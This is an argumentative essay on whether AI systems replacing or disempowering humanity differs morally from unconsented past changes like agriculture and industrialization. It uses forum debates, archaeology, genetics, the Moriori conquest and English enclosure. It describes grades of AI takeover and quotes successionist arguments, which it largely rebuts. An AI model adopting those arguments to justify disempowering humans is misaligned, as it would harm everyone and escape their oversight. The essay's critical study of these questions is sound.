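# Whether replacing humanity with AI differs from past technological changes that nobody authorized

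## The argument that nobody consented to agriculture or industry either

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems, which either take power from humans or exist on Earth in their place. In the most severe form, AI systems kill humans off. In a less severe form, humans die out peacefully, for example by ceasing to have children, and AI systems remain. In the mildest form, called disempowerment, humans survive but lose effective influence over their societies and their own lives.

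Some people hope AI will replace humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, calls ideologies "successionist" if they present this replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a gathering of people who believe humans should hand the world over to AI even if humans then go extinct. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Others accept some risk of replacement, without seeking it, because advanced AI could improve medicine and increase prosperity.

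According to the consent objection, which applies to both groups, AI developers have no right to bring about humanity's replacement, or to gamble on it, because the people who would be replaced have not agreed. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes the same complaint about the chatbots already on the market, which companies released "without our permission or consent". If the complaint is strong there, it is much stronger against a product that might end or subordinate the species.

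One reply, the precedent argument, is that AI does not need humanity's agreement because humanity never agreed to the earlier changes that remade it. Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics and ethics of AI, made this argument in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. The debate took place under Barnett (2024), *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which proposed giving AI agents legal rights such as owning property and making contracts. A critic wrote that a sane world would make sure that nobody disempowered humans violently or without their consent, though a substantial risk might be acceptable if people broadly agreed to take it in exchange for the benefits. Barnett answered that consent makes sense for individuals facing specific circumstances but much less sense for a society, and asked whether society had consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution. Barnett thought collective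 consent was neither meaningful nor practically achievable in such cases, and preferred to weigh costs and benefits.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made a related point in a forum post on the fear that humanity will "lose control of its future". Nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would become more rigid. Nobody chose the modern world either. Garfinkel wrote that as long as competition is fierce or random drift substantial, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". The post is about control and does not mention consent, but it could be used to make a version of the precedent argument that is not in Barnett's remark.

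### What "consent" can mean

Much of the argument's appeal depends on how loosely people use the word "consent". Individual consent is one person's agreement to what someone does to her, as when a patient agrees to an operation. Collective consent is agreement by a whole group, as when flatmates all agree to take in a dog. In this debate, the group is a whole society or species. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. For example, a diner who orders a meal has agreed to pay for it, though nobody mentioned money. Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give if they were informed and asked. A surgeon relies on it when treating an unconscious accident victim.

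Authorization is permission that comes from a procedure binding even those who disagree. When a town votes to build a bypass, the residents who voted against it have not consented in any ordinary sense, yet they have to accept the road. Much of the complaint against AI companies is about missing authorization. Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024), a Harvard essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work), calls for a "democratic greenlight" and not merely guardrails, on the grounds that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals, at least through representatives. Such a greenlight requires a majority and a fair procedure, not unanimous consent.

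Individual farmers who chose to plant may have consented to agriculture even if their societies never did. And the lack of unanimous agreement to a change doesn't show whether a legitimate body approved it.

### The appeal to consistency

The commonest version of the precedent argument challenges the objector to be consistent. Its steps are these:

1. Agriculture and industrialization remade humanity without humanity's collective consent.
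2. Going ahead with them was permissible all the same.
3. AI succession does not differ from them in any way that bears on the need for consent.
4. Therefore going ahead with AI succession without collective consent is permissible too.

Barnett has raised this challenge several times. In a February 2024 post on *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett observed that a rule of thumb against gigantic changes would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution, and asked whether effective altruists would accept that implication. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, asked whether humanity would have done better if Britain had industrialized far more cautiously, and saw no reason to believe so. The fullest statement is the essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, which likens a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880. Barnett argues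 there that farming ended the world hunter-gatherers knew, and that people now living face the loss of their own familiar world in exchange for prosperity, a trade Barnett is "happy to take".

A critic can refute this version by denying premise 2 or premise 3. Hardly anyone now wants farming undone, which seems to support premise 2, but people can be glad of an outcome without thinking that anyone had the right to impose it. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be very glad they met without approving of the war. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* argues that the agricultural and industrial revolutions each harmed the vast majority of the people immediately affected, though it accepts that the long-run effects were good. If some of that harm was a wrong, then the past changes are examples of people wronging others on a large scale, and such examples don't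 justify further changes. A slave trader in 1780 could not have justified his next voyage by pointing to the previous hundred voyages. Precedent carries weight in law because a court with authority heard the earlier case and ruled on it, and no such authority ever ruled on agriculture.

The comparison also relies on hindsight. One forum user, Michael_PJ, replied to Barnett that the industrial revolution turned out well, but that this does not show caution would have been wrong beforehand. Another user objected to an earlier version of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* that the first farmers planted crops because they expected to eat the bread, and might well have refused had they foreseen invasion and replacement. Barnett granted that those ancestors understood the trade they were making less well than people do today, but maintained that it was a good one. When a third user pointed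 out that most foragers had made no such trade, Barnett agreed and said the parallel still holds, because most of humanity is not developing AI and only a small number of people are deciding. This concession preserves the analogy but weakens it as a reply to the consent objection, which is precisely that a small number of people are deciding.

Even when the appeal to consistency succeeds, it should persuade only people who accept premise 2. Someone who is certain that succession requires consent, and who finds no relevant difference between it and industrialization, may instead conclude that industrialization also required consent and that the people who imposed it did wrong. I think few would conclude this about industry as a whole, though many would about particular parts of it.

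### The claim that collective consent is impossible

Barnett's remark in the 2024 thread points to a more ambitious argument, which does not rely on anyone's approval of the past:

1. Nobody is bound by a requirement that nobody could meet.
2. Nobody could obtain the consent of humanity as a whole to a change of this size.
3. Therefore nothing binds AI developers to obtain humanity's consent.

The first premise is plausible for duties to do something, but the consent requirement is a duty not to do this to people unless they agree. Developers can always comply with it by holding back. A doctor who cannot reach a patient to ask about an experimental, non-urgent operation does not gain permission to operate, and being unable to ask is a reason not to go ahead.

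Barnett answers that holding back is not neutral. He argues that society-wide caution usually takes regulation and coercion, restricts people's freedom to innovate, and leaves people to die whom faster medical progress would have saved. Those people have not consented to a pause. This is a serious point, and it means that a dispute over AI cannot be settled by favoring whichever side would change the least. But the point supports having a procedure for deciding between two impositions, and societies have long used authorization for that purpose, so the need for permission remains.

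The second premise is true if consent means the actual agreement of every person alive, but that standard would forbid nearly everything. The premise is much weaker when applied to authorization. The historical cases show that consent was absent and could not have been obtained at the time, but not that it is unobtainable now. Foragers had no way to put a question to the whole species, whereas modern states have legislatures, treaties and referendums. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, proposes involving the public through citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people deliberate on a question before reaching a view. Such methods may fail, or may exclude most of the world. But to establish the premise, a defender would have to show that none of them could confer even approximate legitimacy, and the example of agriculture cannot show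 that.

Barnett's other claim, that collective consent is not meaningful, is harder to dismiss, since a society may not be the kind of thing that can agree to anything. But the objector can appeal to individual consent instead. Barnett allows that consent makes sense for individuals in specific circumstances, and being killed by an AI system is a specific circumstance. Each of the world's eight billion people would have their own claim against it. Barnett's claim therefore weakens the consent objection least at the gravest grade of succession, where AI systems kill people. It weakens the objection more if humanity dies out peacefully, because nobody need suffer any act they refused and the loss, if there is one, seems to belong to humanity and to no one in particular. Disempowerment falls between the two, since each person loses something but much of what they lose is a share in collective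 decisions.

The critic in the 2024 thread tested how much weight Barnett placed on impossibility. He proposed a hypothetical panel of 100 people, drawn at random from everyone who is literate and speaks English. The panel would spend several months reading and talking to experts, then decide what trade-off to make between faster AI and the risk of violent disempowerment, and whether speeding up AI worldwide was good. The critic asked what the panel would conclude, and whether strong opposition from it would change Barnett's mind.

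Barnett denied that such a panel would reveal much about people's preferences, because the question involves difficult matters of fact and ethics, which people reason about quite differently from what they want for their own lives. Barnett also considered a few months of study too short, arguing that societies are right to trust people with doctorates over newly informed laypeople on vaccine policy. Barnett guessed that the panel would defer to mainstream experts and recommend continuing at roughly the current pace, perhaps slightly slower, with more regulation of matters such as job losses and harm to children. A sizeable minority, Barnett expected, would insist on staying ahead of China. Even a verdict in favour of a pause would probably not change Barnett's mind, though that would depend on how the exercise was run.

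These objections concern the panel's competence and what it would measure, and they would stand even if collective consent were easy to obtain. Barnett has a fair point that 100 English speakers cannot authorize anything for the species. The panel is better understood as a way to estimate hypothetical consent, meaning what people would accept if they were informed. Barnett's own case seems to need such an estimate, as the arithmetic shows.

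Barnett would gladly accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in that decade. Both judgments follow from the expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, far fewer than a billion, while ten points amount to 800 million, far more than the somewhat under 100 million from a one-year delay. But this calculation counts a death from old age the same as a death caused by someone else's gamble. Since the people who would bear the risk are largely those who would benefit from the cures, the developer resembles a surgeon who operates without asking because the odds are good. People usually defend such a surgeon by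 saying that the patient would have agreed. Barnett prefers to infer that agreement from how people value their own lives, and would set aside what they said after months of deliberation. I find this the least secure step in the position, because people should be able to correct an inference about what they want.

### The claim that there is no control to lose

Garfinkel's history suggests a third argument, directed at the thought that succession would rob humanity of something it now has:

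1. AI succession can wrong humanity by taking away its control over the future only if humanity has such control.
2. No generation has ever had it.
3. Therefore AI succession does not wrong humanity in that way.

Garfinkel uses this history to replace a vague worry with more specific ones, not to reassure anyone. If the arrival of powerful AI goes badly, even the most powerful individuals may have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity may miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating and then making some arrangements permanent. Garfinkel also distinguishes whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it, two questions that people conflate when they talk about "losing control." AI could lead to a world much worse by present values than the farming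 world was by the values of hunter-gatherers, even if people today have no less say over the long run than hunter-gatherers had.

The distinction limits what the no-loss argument can prove. Garfinkel illustrates it with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. Those humans may have no less control over the distant future than foragers did twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Consent most obviously protects control over one's own life, which people can lose even if they never had any control over the distant future.

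A commenter on the post identified a further weakness in premise 1. Even if humanity has never controlled its future, it might still have the potential to do so, and succession could destroy that potential. Similarly, a trustee who spends a child's inheritance takes something from the child, even though the child has never managed the money. Another commenter suggested that AI will take control one way or another, so shaping its arrival is humanity's first and last opportunity. Garfinkel made premise 2 conditional on strong competition or drift. Where states coordinate, people might choose more of their future than their ancestors could. Garfinkel's example of a missed chance, the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons, failed for political reasons.

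A defender can fall back on the claim that human control was never worth much, or that AI systems deserve a share of it. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the primary goal, and the economist Robin Hanson regards AIs as humanity's descendants. Those positions need their own defence, because the fact that no past generation steered history does not justify them.

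### When a difference counts

The appeal to consistency remains the hardest version of this argument to answer, because objectors must say what sets AI succession apart from earlier changes. Critics have proposed four differences. The change may be irreversible, and it may be larger than any before it. Some of the people bringing it about may intend the replacement, whereas nobody planned the spread of farming. It may also end the population whose consent is in question, leaving no one to complain, seek a remedy or approve afterward.

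The analogy between replacing humanity with AI and adopting agriculture or industry fails only if the AI case has a feature that the past cases lack and that bears on why people want consent. AI systems run on silicon chips, which is new but irrelevant to consent. The fact that many people will suffer during the transition is relevant, but people also suffered during the past ones. People want consent for at least two reasons. It protects them from harms that others may misjudge or ignore, and it respects their authority over their own lives even when they would choose badly.

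The test is hard to pass, as the debate over irreversibility shows. The forum user emre kaplan argued that AI's effects would probably be irreversible, so it is valuable to spend time learning first. Barnett replied that all actions are in a sense irreversible and large changes are merely more so. On that view, the objection is just a general preference for delaying large changes, which would apply to the industrial revolution too. Claims about scale have a similar problem. South Africa's Daily Maverick compares today's technology owners with the magnates who held railways, oil wells and newspapers, and says the difference is "scale without borders and influence over cognition". To pass the test, that difference would have to be more than a larger version of what the magnates already did. It might be, if influence over what people believe weakens their ability to refuse.

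*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* most directly disputes what seems the clearest of the four differences, the end of the affected population. The essay points out that war, slavery and population replacement drove entire hunter-gatherer cultures to extinction, and that for their members, who had little notion of a shared humanity, this was the end of the world. If so, agriculture did to some peoples what AI might do to all of them, and the first part of the test is in doubt.

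## Agriculture: a change that no one decided and some peoples did not survive

Agriculture is the oldest change that the precedent argument relies on, and probably the largest. Over several thousand years, people in many parts of the world went from living mainly on wild plants and animals to living on crops and herds. Nobody voted on this change, but saying that nobody consented to it groups together people who had very different amounts of say. A woman who scattered seed beside her hut in Syria could have chosen not to, but her descendants some centuries later could not have fed their children without the harvest. A forager on the Danish coast whose hunting grounds filled up with farmers from the south may have had no say at all.

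### How farming began

People invented farming independently at least six to ten times in roughly the past 12,000 years, according to *Spread of the cycles*, a paper on feedbacks in human history. Farming then spread to many other societies, but not all.

Archaeologists can follow the process in some detail in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean coast to western Iran. People at Jeftelik in western Syria harvested wild cereals about 14,000 years ago. They sometimes cut the stems with sickles, but according to *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* this was a small part of a flexible way of gathering plants. Later, people at Chogha Golan in Iran may have sown wild barley on tilled soil, which *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* describes as cultivation before domestication. Plants became domesticated once repeated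 sowing and reaping had favoured those whose ripe grain stayed on the stalk, which made the grain easier to harvest but left the plants unable to spread their own seed. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes the transition as a series of small steps, each giving people slightly more control over their plant food.

Those steps could be very far apart. The economist Samuel Bowles notes in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011) that people could in principle fully domesticate a wild cereal in fewer than ten generations, whereas rice in China may have taken as long as 5,000 years. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow take this slowness as a sign that people kept cultivation as a sideline for thousands of years and avoided being tied to it. James C. Scott's *Against the Grain* (2017)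 similarly describes people in early Mesopotamia combining crops with herding, fishing and gathering long before the first states. Scott argues that states later favoured grain because tax collectors could see, measure and store it. By then, people other than the farmers were often deciding what farmers should grow.

People made small decisions about farming before there were tax collectors. Some foragers had already settled in villages where wild food was plentiful. When the weather worsened or the game moved away, Bowles says in WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), they could return to a wandering life or stay and use what they knew about seeds. They stayed. Their villages were small enough for people to discuss the choice, and a family that disliked the plan could perhaps have left. The villagers may therefore have really consented, individually and even collectively, but only to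 planting something that spring, not to the granaries, landlords and measles that came later.

### Whether the first farmers got a good bargain

A defender of the precedent argument might reply that the villagers would have agreed to the whole package if someone had explained it, because farming was simply a better way to make a living. Bowles tested the last part of this claim. He estimated how much food an hour of work brought in, using figures for recent foragers and for recent farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. The comparison is harder than it sounds, because grain takes a lot of work after the harvest and some of it rots or goes back into the ground as seed. Bowles's measure for a crop is

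calories per hour = (K × f × c × μ) / (H × (p + s × (1 + δd)))

K is the kilograms harvested in H hours of field work, f is the share that is edible and survives processing, and c is the calories per kilogram. In the denominator, p is the hours of husking and grinding per hour of field work, and s is the kilograms a farmer must harvest to have one kilogram ready to process. The other terms account for two drawbacks of farming. Relying on a couple of crops raises the risk of a bad year, so μ reduces the yield. The work also comes months before the meal, so δ (a yearly discount rate) and d (the delay in years) increase the effective labor.

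Before adjusting for risk and delay, cultivated cereals returned 1,041 kilocalories an hour and wild foods 1,662, so cultivation brought in about 63% as much. Adjusting for both lowers the figure to 58 or 59%. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the data on foragers come from few populations and vary widely. But most of the known biases favor farming. Modern cereals yield far more than the first ones did, metal tools help farmers more than foragers, and farming societies long ago pushed foragers off the richest coasts and rivers. Bowles also raised the farming yields by about 8% because land was more abundant in early times.

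Bowles explains why anyone would still plant by distinguishing the average hour of foraging from the last hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forager averages 1,600 kilocalories an hour but gets only 900 from the last and least rewarding hour of the day, spent digging up poor roots. If an hour of planting returns 1,000, she gains by swapping that one hour but would lose by swapping them all. Small steps towards farming can therefore make sense even though a complete switch does not. Once a family lives mainly by farming, it would lose by farming more, because the wild foods it still gathers are the best ones.

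To explain why people nevertheless came to rely on farming, Bowles looks at groups instead of families. In a few places with unusual soil or weather, farming may have been worthwhile as a main livelihood. Families who stayed in one place could raise more children than families who had to carry them. Farmers also had stores and herds worth stealing, which may have led them to invest in weapons, and they lived more densely, so they could push into their neighbours' land. On this account, farming could spread across a continent without making anybody's work lighter. Its spread required at most the consent of the people who took it up, not of the neighbours whose land they moved into.

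### Why it was hard to go back

Population growth also made the choice to farm irreversible. This is a ratchet, a process in which each step makes going back harder, even though nobody chose the end state.

A group can come to depend on farming without anyone noticing. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people live on land that can feed 1,500 foragers. They have begun to plant a little, and their number grows by 0.1% a year. After t years there are 1,000 × 1.001^t people, which passes 1,500 when t = ln 1.5 / ln 1.001, or after about 406 years. That is some 16 generations of 25 years each. In the first generation the group gains about 25 people, or one extra baby a year. For four centuries, anyone who dislikes farming can propose giving it up, and the land will still feed everybody. No generation notices when the group passes the limit, because that year looks just like the one before. A century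 later there are about 1,658 people, and giving up farming would leave nearly a tenth of them without food.

Asking for consent at any one moment would therefore not have helped much. Early generations were free to refuse, but they had no reason to think anything was at stake and would have agreed to something harmless. By the time people could see what was at stake, they were no longer free to refuse, because the alternative was hunger.

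The example simplifies a good deal. Real foragers can move, land has no sharp limit, and crowding may not have started farming (some evidence suggests that foragers took it up while their numbers were falling). *Spread of the cycles* describes a critical population density above which some farming becomes worthwhile, and treats the early transition as reversible, citing historical cases of people who returned to foraging. But if population size is what keeps people farming, a fall in population should allow them to return to foraging.

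Something like this may have happened in Britain. Cereals arrived there around 4000 BC, and most Britons later stopped growing them. In *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (the Neolithic begins in each region with farming), Stevens and Fuller (2012) argued that people lived largely by herding between about 3300 and 1500 BC. They used more than 700 radiocarbon dates, each measured directly on the remains of a crop or an edible wild plant. Dates on cereals become very rare after about 3350 BC and more common again only towards 2300 BC, while people went on leaving hazelnut shells.

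*Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?* (Bishop 2015) disputed the claim with evidence from Scottish sites where cereal growing seems to have continued. Stevens and Fuller replied in *Alternative strategies to agriculture* (2015) that, of thirteen sites they reviewed on the Scottish mainland, only four had clearly more than ten grains. They added that a single grain proves little, because 19% of the crop remains in their own study turned out to be much later grains that had moved into older soil. They accepted that people on the Scottish islands kept growing cereals until about 2850 BC, and that a few mainland farms may have lasted longer than they first thought. Their general picture holds up reasonably well, though nobody can rule out scattered farms that left no trace.

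A farming people could therefore drop its main crop and remain an organized society, since the same people built Stonehenge. But they may not have chosen to give up grain. Stevens and Fuller blame a change in climate that made harvests unreliable, and they estimate from the number of radiocarbon dates that by about 2350 BC the population of mainland Britain had fallen to roughly a quarter of its earlier level. If they are right, people could live on herds and hazelnuts instead because so many others had died or had never been born, which nobody would call a right to withdraw.

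### What farming cost the farmers

For a long time, the main evidence that early farmers suffered was their short skeletons. But height depends on genes as well as on food and illness in childhood, and the farmers of prehistoric Europe mostly descended from different people than the foragers before them. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes from those of childhood conditions. They studied 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, using each person's DNA and a height estimated from the long bones. From the DNA they computed a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on height, then checked whether each person was taller or shorter than the score predicted.

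After adjusting for predicted height, the 46 Neolithic people were on average 3.82 centimetres shorter than the 23 foragers who lived before farming. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Height then recovered. By the same measure, people of the Copper Age were 1.95 centimetres taller than Neolithic people, those of the Bronze Age 2.70 and those of the Iron Age 3.27.

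The result is weaker than it first appears. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's general ancestry, the gap between foragers and early farmers shrank to 2.82 centimetres, a gap that chance would produce about one time in eight. They think this adjustment goes too far because it partly counts the same genes twice, but they still advise caution. The polygenic score also explained only about 8% of the variation in height. However, *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, also found stunted growth among early farmers, followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that most studies since the 1980s agree, and attributes the decline to famine, a narrower diet and infections spread in crowded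 settlements.

*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies while their population was growing. It suggests that women's bodies may have put energy into more frequent births at the expense of their own growth. Farming left people with more descendants but quite possibly made individual lives worse.

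These findings matter for consent because the people who ended up shorter had not chosen to farm. Adults who switched from game to grain kept their height. The loss fell on children, who had no say in what their parents planted, and on descendants born many generations after anyone could have chosen otherwise. The recovery came thousands of years later, too late to help them.

### Whether farming was a mistake

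In his 1987 essay *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, the geographer Jared Diamond argued that farming had brought malnutrition, epidemics and class divisions to people who had eaten better and worked less as foragers. He wrote that people had chosen to produce more food rather than limit their numbers.

An essay from Roots of Progress, a newsletter that defends technological progress, grants that the first farmers probably worked harder and ate worse, but rejects calling agriculture a mistake. It argues that a mistake implies a choice, and that foragers could neither steer their societies nor grasp that such a large change was under way. In its account, rising population or a changing climate led or forced them into farming. Two sentences later, though, the essay credits "those who did choose to settle down" with laying the foundation of civilization.

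The slip is easy to understand, because people did choose to settle, sow and keep goats, though nobody compared a world with agriculture to a world without it and chose between them. Diamond's word "mistake" therefore fits badly, since a mistake needs someone who weighed the options and got them wrong. The skeletons moderately support his separate assessment of the consequences for the first few thousand years.

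The reply from Roots of Progress weakens the precedent argument. If nobody was in a position to choose agriculture, then it was not something people did without permission, any more than the end of the Ice Age was. So the slow drift into farming, which Garfinkel used to show that no generation steers history, is a poor guide to what a person who can choose is allowed to do. A defender of the argument needs a case in which people did something to other people. The history of farming includes such cases too, because farmers spread beyond the places where farming began.

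### The foragers who disappeared

Archaeologists argued for more than a century about whether farming reached northern Europe because farmers moved in or because local foragers copied their neighbours. DNA from old bones has largely settled the matter for Britain and Denmark, where it shows that farmers moved in.

In *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared the genomes of six British foragers with those of 67 Neolithic Britons. Nearly all the foragers' ancestry matched that of other foragers in western Europe. The Neolithic Britons drew on average about 74% of their ancestry from farmers whose forebears had lived around the Aegean Sea, and none drew less than 56%.

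The remaining quarter of the British farmers' ancestry came mostly from foragers on the continent, with whom the farmers' ancestors had mixed while spreading west. The British farmers had only about 10% more forager ancestry than early farmers in Iberia. Brace and colleagues found signs of recent mixing only in western Scotland, where two people from Raschoille Cave seem to have had forager ancestors roughly four generations back. Forager ancestry recovered later in the Neolithic elsewhere in Europe, but not in Britain.

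*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) covers 7,300 years, and 38 of its genomes belong to foragers. For about 4,500 years the foragers of Denmark were genetically one population, even while their tools changed. Then, around 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly. Denmark's early farmers had between 10 and 35% forager ancestry in total, but the local foragers contributed less than about 10%, only to some of the farmers, and mostly several centuries after the change.

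The Danish case also bears on who could refuse farming. Farmers had lived to the south for a thousand years before farming entered Denmark. Denmark's foragers seem to have known of them, since axes of a foreign type suggest that the two groups traded, yet the foragers went on fishing and hunting. They may not have wanted to farm, and Allentoft and colleagues suggest that they may have been numerous and warlike enough to keep intruders out. Or the climate may not have suited the crops until later. If the foragers were refusing to farm, they succeeded for some forty generations before farming took hold.

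No one knows what happened to these people. Allentoft and colleagues write of the last foragers of Denmark, "We do not know how the Mesolithic Ertebølle population disappeared". Genomes show who left descendants, but not how everyone else died. Farmers may have killed the foragers, driven them from the best fishing grounds, or brought diseases. Brace and colleagues suggest that Britain may have had few foragers to begin with.

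Foragers can leave only a faint genetic trace even when farmers absorb all of them peacefully. Suppose 1,000 farmers arrive among 1,000 foragers, and the farmers increase by 1% a year while the number of foragers stays constant. After 300 years there are nearly 20,000 farmers, and if the two groups then merge completely, foragers account for less than 5% of the merged population's ancestry. A low share of local ancestry is therefore not evidence for or against massacre.

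At least one forager seems to have joined the newcomers. Dragsholm Man, who lived in Denmark at about the time the farmers came, had wholly local forager ancestry, but his bones show that he ate a farmer's diet, and he was buried with a farmer's goods. He may have chosen to join them, or he may have had nowhere else to go. A people can come to an end because its young men and women gradually leave to join the neighbours, without anything being done to anyone against their will, which resembles the peaceful grade of AI succession. It can also end because the neighbours kill its members, which resembles the worst grade, and the same DNA evidence would fit either case.

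About a thousand years after the farmers arrived in Denmark, people with ancestry from the grasslands north of the Black Sea replaced them in turn, almost as thoroughly. Local farmers contributed only 3 to 18% of the ancestry of the population that followed. There are more clues to the cause this time, including archaeological signs of violence in the period and DNA evidence of widespread plague, which Allentoft and colleagues suggest may have weakened the farmers before the newcomers came. In southwestern Britain too, most people who lived after about 2550 BC had predominantly newcomer ancestry, according to *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* (2026). But replacement was not inevitable. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow* found a population along the lower Dnipro in Ukraine that persisted for more than 4,000 years, through the end of the Neolithic,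 while newcomers brought the change almost everywhere else in Europe.

This evidence supports part of what Barnett says about the fate of hunter-gatherers, since whole populations did come to an end as farming spread. But it does not establish war or slavery in these early cases. Because nobody knows what acts were involved, objectors cannot cite them as known crimes, nor can defenders cite them as acts that everyone now accepts.

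### The Moriori

Judging such an event requires a case with witnesses. The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Their ancestors were Polynesian farmers, but tropical crops would not grow in the cool climate, so the islanders lived on seals, fish, shellfish and birds. They also kept a law against killing, which they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku.

In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, landed on the islands with muskets and seed potatoes. Other tribes with muskets had driven them from their own land. About 1,700 Moriori lived on the islands. The Moriori men held a council, where some of the younger ones wanted to fight, but the elders held that Nunuku's law still bound them. The council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands. The newcomers attacked before the offer could take effect, killing some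 300 people and enslaving the rest. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 and let the slavery continue. By 1862, after killings, forced labour and disease, only 101 of the original Moriori population remained.

Unlike with the Danish foragers, we know who made the decision and whether the people affected consented. Identifiable people decided to take the islands. The Moriori met, deliberated and chose a different arrangement, but the invaders ignored their choice. The Moriori's collective consent was therefore possible to seek and definite enough to mean something.

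The conquerors also defended themselves by citing precedent. When the Native Land Court, a colonial court that ruled on Māori land titles, heard rival claims to the islands in 1870, one of them testified that they had taken the land and its people according to custom. His testimony accurately described what Māori tribes had done to one another in those decades. The court awarded the conquerors more than 97% of the land.

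Few people would defend that ruling now. After Tommy Solomon, whom newspapers called the last full-blooded Moriori, died in 1933, many New Zealanders came to believe, wrongly, that the people had died out. Michael King's history *Moriori: A People Rediscovered* (1989) did much to correct that belief. About a thousand people described themselves as Moriori in the 2018 census. In 2020 the New Zealand government signed a settlement with them that included compensation and an apology for its own part, such as its failure to end their enslavement promptly. In the nineteenth century British colonists also came close to destroying the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, whose descendants survive today, and historians and governments judge that at least as harshly.

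Better-equipped settlers have more than once ended a people or nearly done so, so an objector would be wrong to say that no technological change before AI threatened the existence of the people it affected. AI succession in its worst form would differ by ending every people together. But these precedents do little to help someone defend it, because in the closest cases the record shows who decided and who refused, and the settlers are judged to have done wrong. The Land Court did treat earlier conquests as permission for the latest one, and the Moriori now count that among their grievances against it.

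## Industrialization: consent refused, then correction by those who lived through it

Unlike the last foragers of Denmark, who left no record of what they thought about farming, people in industrializing Britain left petitions and records of trials and parliamentary debates. No one decided that Britain should industrialize, but between about 1760 and 1840 particular people decided to divide up commons, repeal laws against machines and hang men who smashed them, often after hearing from those who stood to lose. By 1918 workers and their allies had changed many of the terms of industrialization.

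### How Parliament enclosed a parish

In many English villages around 1750, a farmer's land lay in strips scattered across three large open fields. Villagers with little land had rights on other people's land, such as the right to graze a cow on the common, cut turf for fuel or put animals on the stubble after harvest. Enclosure abolished those rights and turned the land into compact private farms. It changed property law rather than technology, but it left many villagers dependent on wages shortly before machines began to do their work.

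Landowners had long been able to enclose a whole parish (roughly a village and its land) if every one of them agreed. In the eighteenth century Parliament established a procedure that could override the holdouts. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, describe how it worked:

1. Petition. Landowners who wanted enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and fixed the petition to the church door on three summer Sundays. They sent Parliament the draft with a list of every landowner, the value of each holding, and whether its owner was for, against or indifferent.
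2. Bill. A committee, typically of local MPs, checked the draft against Parliament's rules, and the House then voted on it.
3. Commissioners. The act named commissioners, usually three, and a surveyor. The surveyor mapped the land while the commissioners heard villagers' claims to it.
4. Award. The commissioners allotted the new plots, posted the result on the church door and had someone read it aloud. Villagers could appeal to the courts.

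In Kingston Deverill, the commissioners first met in June 1782 and made their award in August 1785.

Parliament measured agreement to enclosure by the value of the land each owner held, not by the number of owners. It usually expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the value to agree, though it fixed no figure until 1836, and the local history site Berkshire Enclosure puts the legal minimum at a simple majority. For example, if a squire owned 60% of a parish's land by value, a second gentleman owned 16%, and 38 smallholders shared the other 24%, the two gentlemen could meet a three-quarters threshold and enclose the parish even if every smallholder objected. A labourer who owned no land but kept a cow on the common was not counted. He could take a claim to the commissioners, but customary rights were often hard to prove. He probably couldn't vote in parliamentary elections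 either, since less than 10% of the population could.

Some of the changes that made the modern world were therefore authorized. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure acts, and most historians now think the process involved little corruption. But the historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", because property owners had written the rules. In 1812 an MP told the Commons that Sir William Meredith had sat on an enclosure committee forty years earlier and heard interested parties complain of troublesome peasants and say that the only way to be rid of them was to hang a few.

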